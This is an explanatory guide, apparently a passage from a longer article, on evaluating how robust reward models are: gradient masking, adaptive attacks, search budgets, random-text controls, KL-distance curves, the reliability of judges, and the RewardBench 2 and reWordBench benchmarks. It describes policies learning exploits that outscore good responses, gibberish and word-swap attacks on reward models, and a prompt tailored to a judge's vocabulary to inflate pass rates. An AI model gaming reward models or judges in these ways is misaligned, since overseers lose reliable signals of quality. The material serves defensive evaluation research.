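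Training then makes the exploits more common. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract the average score of all responses to the same prompt from each response's score. If an exploit scores 5 and the other seven responses score 0, the exploit ends up with about 4.4 and each of the others with about $-0.6$. The update makes the exploit more likely, so later batches contain more exploits and the total for the run is well above 512.

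Ruling this out by sampling is impractical. To show that a run of this length would produce fewer than one exploit on average, the developer would have to check about 1.5 million responses and find no exploits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend searching for failures instead, because a system that no determined attacker can break is also unlikely to fail by chance. A search that finds no failures is good evidence only if the attack is strong.

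### Gradient masking and the adaptive-attack rule

Defensive distillation and some forms of logit pairing looked robust because they masked gradients, which left attacks without a useful direction to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one leading conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

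They traced the masking to three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Some defences contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real operation forwards and uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient.
- Others add randomness, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third kind runs a long chain of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

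One of the seven defences replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80 percent under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth substitute for the encoding and lowered accuracy to 30 percent, below the 47 percent that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. There was already reason to doubt the 80 percent figure, because the original tests included attacked images made for a different network that lowered accuracy to 67 percent, and an attack with full access to the defended network should have lowered it at least as far.

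The two defences without masked gradients were adversarial training and a variant that also pulls the outputs for clean and attacked images together. The variant's claims held up, but it had claimed only 16 percent accuracy under an attack against which standard adversarial training kept more than 70 percent.

Reward models can mask gradients too. Beigi and colleagues' method multiplies the reward by a power of an auditor's confidence. If the auditor's raw output is $-10$, its confidence is 0.000045, and the square of that confidence has a slope of about four billionths with respect to the raw output. A gradient attack on the product therefore has almost no gradient to follow, whereas the logarithm of the confidence has a slope of about 1. The Qwen process reward model, which withstood a gradient attack but not policy training, may be an example of masking in practice. Its reward is the lowest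 step score, so the gradient passes through only one step at a time.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without the gradient beat attacks with it.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Success stays below 100 percent even when the attack has no limit.

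Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence worked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case. For text, the second sign can also be a false alarm. Word swaps chosen using only scores fooled Tamber and colleagues' undefended reward model slightly more often than gradient-guided swaps did, probably because the gradient only roughly estimates the effect of replacing a whole token.

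The more dependable safeguard is the adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one designed with knowledge of how the defence works, after its developers have fixed every detail. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) also supports this approach, calling much of the reported progress against attackers with full access illusory.

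The same has since happened to defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human guidance to bypass 12 defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. It concluded that static benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a defence is robust.

### Step 1: state what the attacker may change and see

Carlini and colleagues recommend specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities when testing a defence. For a reward model, the goal defines what counts as a successful attack, such as getting a worse response to outscore a better one. The attacker may know only the scores, or also the weights, the hidden states and any detector. Its capabilities include whether it must edit a given response or can write its own, and how many candidates it may score.

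In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights. It may query the defended system for up to 10 rounds per attack, and carries nothing over from one web page to the next.

Those limits would be far too tight for a reward model. A policy in training receives hundreds of thousands of scores and applies what it learns on one prompt to all the others. A test should give the attacker at least that many scores and let it submit any text it chooses. Giving the attacker access to the weights makes the test stricter still.

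Without such a statement, readers may assume that a defence that resists a weak attacker will resist any attacker. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), on a layered defence for systems that answer from retrieved documents, describes its attacker as adaptive but minimal and says that its results don't establish the worst case. A claim about a reward model can be equally specific, so that other researchers can test it and refute it if it is false: "After up to 512 rounds of word swaps by an attacker with the weights, fewer than 10 percent of rejected responses outscore the chosen one."

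### Step 2: use attacks that the defence was not trained on

A reward model that withstands the attack it was trained against may have learned only to recognise that attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, training against a fixed set of attacks quickly failed once the attacks adapted.

Training a reward model to resist one attack might make it more vulnerable to another. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, inserted sentences raised the undefended reward model's score in 2.33 percent of attempts. After training on perturbed token embeddings, the figure was 3.97 percent at low strength, 1.99 at medium and 4.01 at high. This uneven pattern could be chance variation between training runs, but a test that used only edits would have missed it.

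The attacks should also be of different kinds. A reasonable set includes a search that edits responses, a policy trained to attack the reward model, and a search outside natural language. Athalye and colleagues recommend judging a defence by the most successful attack on each input instead of averaging over attacks. If three attacks each fool the reward model on 60 percent of responses, independently, at least one succeeds on about 94 percent.

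### Step 3: attack the whole defended system

If the defence includes a detector, an ensemble or a distance penalty, the attack should maximise the reward that the policy would receive after all of these are applied. Testing each part separately can make the combination look safe when nobody has searched for a response that gets past every part at once. Beigi and colleagues train their hacker in much this way.

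Some detectors fail even without such a search. Athalye and colleagues examined a detector that flags images based on their distances to neighbouring examples. It missed attacked images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest repeating the attack with parts of the defence removed to show which part provides the protection. For detectors, they ask for the false alarm rate at every threshold. Even a detector that flags only 1 percent of good responses could penalise about 5,000 of them in a run of 512,000.

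### Step 4: raise the search budget until the results settle

An attack can appear to fail when it only needs a larger search. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retriever, a model that scores how well a passage answers a search query. They made simple edits to irrelevant passages and counted the attack as successful when a passage ranked first. They ran the attack once with a limit of 8,192 scored versions per passage and once with a limit of 131,072.

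| Retriever | Small search (128 steps) | Large search (512 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Strong adversarial training on these edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training appears to prevent 87 percent of successful attacks when measured with the small search, but 22 percent when measured with the large one. The experiment didn't use a reward model, although Tamber and colleagues ran the same search procedure on reward models. The experiment also didn't show that attack success had levelled off at 512 steps.

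Carlini and colleagues advise checking that doubling the number of attack steps no longer raises the success rate, and plotting the success rate against the attack budget. Developers may be tempted to stop earlier because long attacks take a lot of compute. The 512-step search with gradient-guided swaps took about 24 hours on one H100 chip for each 3-billion-parameter reward model.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is only partly true of reward models, because a defence that makes exploits harder to find may hold until training ends. Tamber and colleagues report the average number of attack steps, which can be used to compare defences in this way. But a policy reuses an exploit on many prompts, so the number of steps needed to attack one response overstates how long the protection will last.

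With a large budget, edits can also turn a bad response into a good one, so the developer has to grade the final texts again and count only those that are still bad.

### Step 5: add a random-text control

The control for an attack that writes freely is random tokens of the same length, and the control for an editing attack is the same number of random edits. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries per example for image classifiers.

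If random text scores about as high as the attack's output, the search has added little, and the reward model overrates unfamiliar text in general. If random text scores higher, the attack isn't working, and its failure is not evidence that the defence is sound. The successful gibberish attack on the top-ranked reward model passed this control, because random tokens never won.

### Step 6: train policies and plot gold reward against KL distance

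The last step is to train new policies against the defended reward model and measure the gold reward at intervals, since a reward model that withstands direct attacks may still produce a bad policy. Training should last several times longer than the planned run and use several random seeds, because a reward model that produces a good policy in one run can produce a bad one in the next.

Plotting the gold reward against training steps can make slow training look like robustness. Suppose after 500 steps a policy has moved a KL distance of 20 nats from its start under an ordinary reward model, but only 10 nats under a hardened one. The second policy may look better only because it has not yet reached the distance at which quality falls. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, policies did move less under hardened reward models. Comparing policies at equal KL distance removes this advantage. The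 number of steps then separately measures how long each reward model can be used.

KL distance alone doesn't measure danger. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the reward model gives the second a score of 1. A policy that raises the second output's probability from 0.33 to 0.40 has moved only 0.013 nats, but its average score is 0.40 too high. A policy that moves 0.28 nats towards the first output has an average score only 0.15 too high. The developer therefore needs the whole curve, including the region close to the start.

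### How far to trust the gold reward

Every step that counts bad responses depends on the gold reward, and each kind of gold reward has its own weakness.

Model judges can overestimate or underestimate an attack's success. When Bukharin and colleagues tested synonym swaps on the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, human judges put the attack's success at 20 percent, DeepSeek-R1 at 56 percent and Llama 405B at 2 percent. A policy or prompt can also become tailored to the judge's preferences. In a production system that Wahi cites, an edited prompt copied the judge's favoured vocabulary, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

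Adding judges helps only if their errors differ, and Wahi warns that all the judges on a panel may favour long answers or familiar phrasing. Published tests of judges may also be too easy. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested judges against many attacks but did not test attackers who know the judge's defence, leaving that for later work.

Human judgement is the better standard, but studies usually collect few human judgements. Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators judge 50 samples for each method. The attack success rates on the two Nemotron models were 83 and 79 percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 73 to 93 and 68 to 90, so they can't show which model is easier to fool. The rate on the Skywork model was 100 percent with a reported standard error of zero, but 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of 94 percent. Measuring a rate near 80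 percent to within 3 percentage points takes about 680 judgements.

A synthetic gold model is cheap and consistent, but it usually labels the training data as well. If Bukharin and colleagues' gold model overrated gibberish buried in a response, a smaller reward model trained on its labels could learn the same error, and the test would miss it because the two models agree. Having people grade a sample of responses at several KL distances, especially the largest, would reveal some of these shared errors.

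### What RewardBench 2 and reWordBench measure

A reward model that gave every response the same score would resist every attack, so a test must also measure accuracy on ordinary text. RewardBench 2 does this. Guessing among the four responses to each prompt scores 25 percent in every domain except Ties. The last column gives the results for the top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Top model |
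|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer the response without factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Prefer the response that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Prefer the correct solution | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer the response that rightly complies or refuses | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer the response that answers the actual question | 98.4% |
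| Ties | 102 | Score every right answer above every wrong one, with little difference between right ones | 81.2 |

The final score weights all domains equally, so one Ties question counts nearly five times as much as one Focus question. Ties comes closest to testing for undeserved reward because it penalises large score gaps between equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when the question asks for a colour of the rainbow.

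Malik and colleagues drew about 70 percent of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unpublished user conversations, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them already. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best models, a higher score on the original benchmark correlated with worse results after policy training.

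*reWordBench* measures something closer to robustness. It applies 28 transformations to the original RewardBench and checks whether the reward model still prefers the better response. The transformations fall into three groups:

- Controlled changes follow a template, such as ten quotation marks on each side of the text.
- Naturalistic changes imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases, and text converted to speech and back.
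- Domain-specific changes target code, mathematics and safety, for example by adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program.

All ten leading reward models tested on the benchmark lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from above 95 percent to 73 percent. The most accurate of the seven models that output a score also lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

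A smaller drop in accuracy on this benchmark doesn't always mean a better reward model. The table compares ordinary training with the developers' own paraphrase training. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the transformations.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
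| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On safety, paraphrase training reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the transformations from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the reward model was less accurate than the ordinary one both before and after them. On difficult chat, the drop halved, but about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy before the transformations.

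The developers expect attacks tailored to one model to do more damage than these fixed transformations. The ranking test can also miss errors, because most transformations alter both responses in the same way. A reward model that added three points to any text in quotation marks would keep the right order and pass, but a policy trained on its scores could gain three points by putting its responses in quotation marks. *reWordBench* found large shifts in raw scores even under some transformations that barely affected accuracy, so anyone using it should compare the scores before and after each change as well as the rankings.
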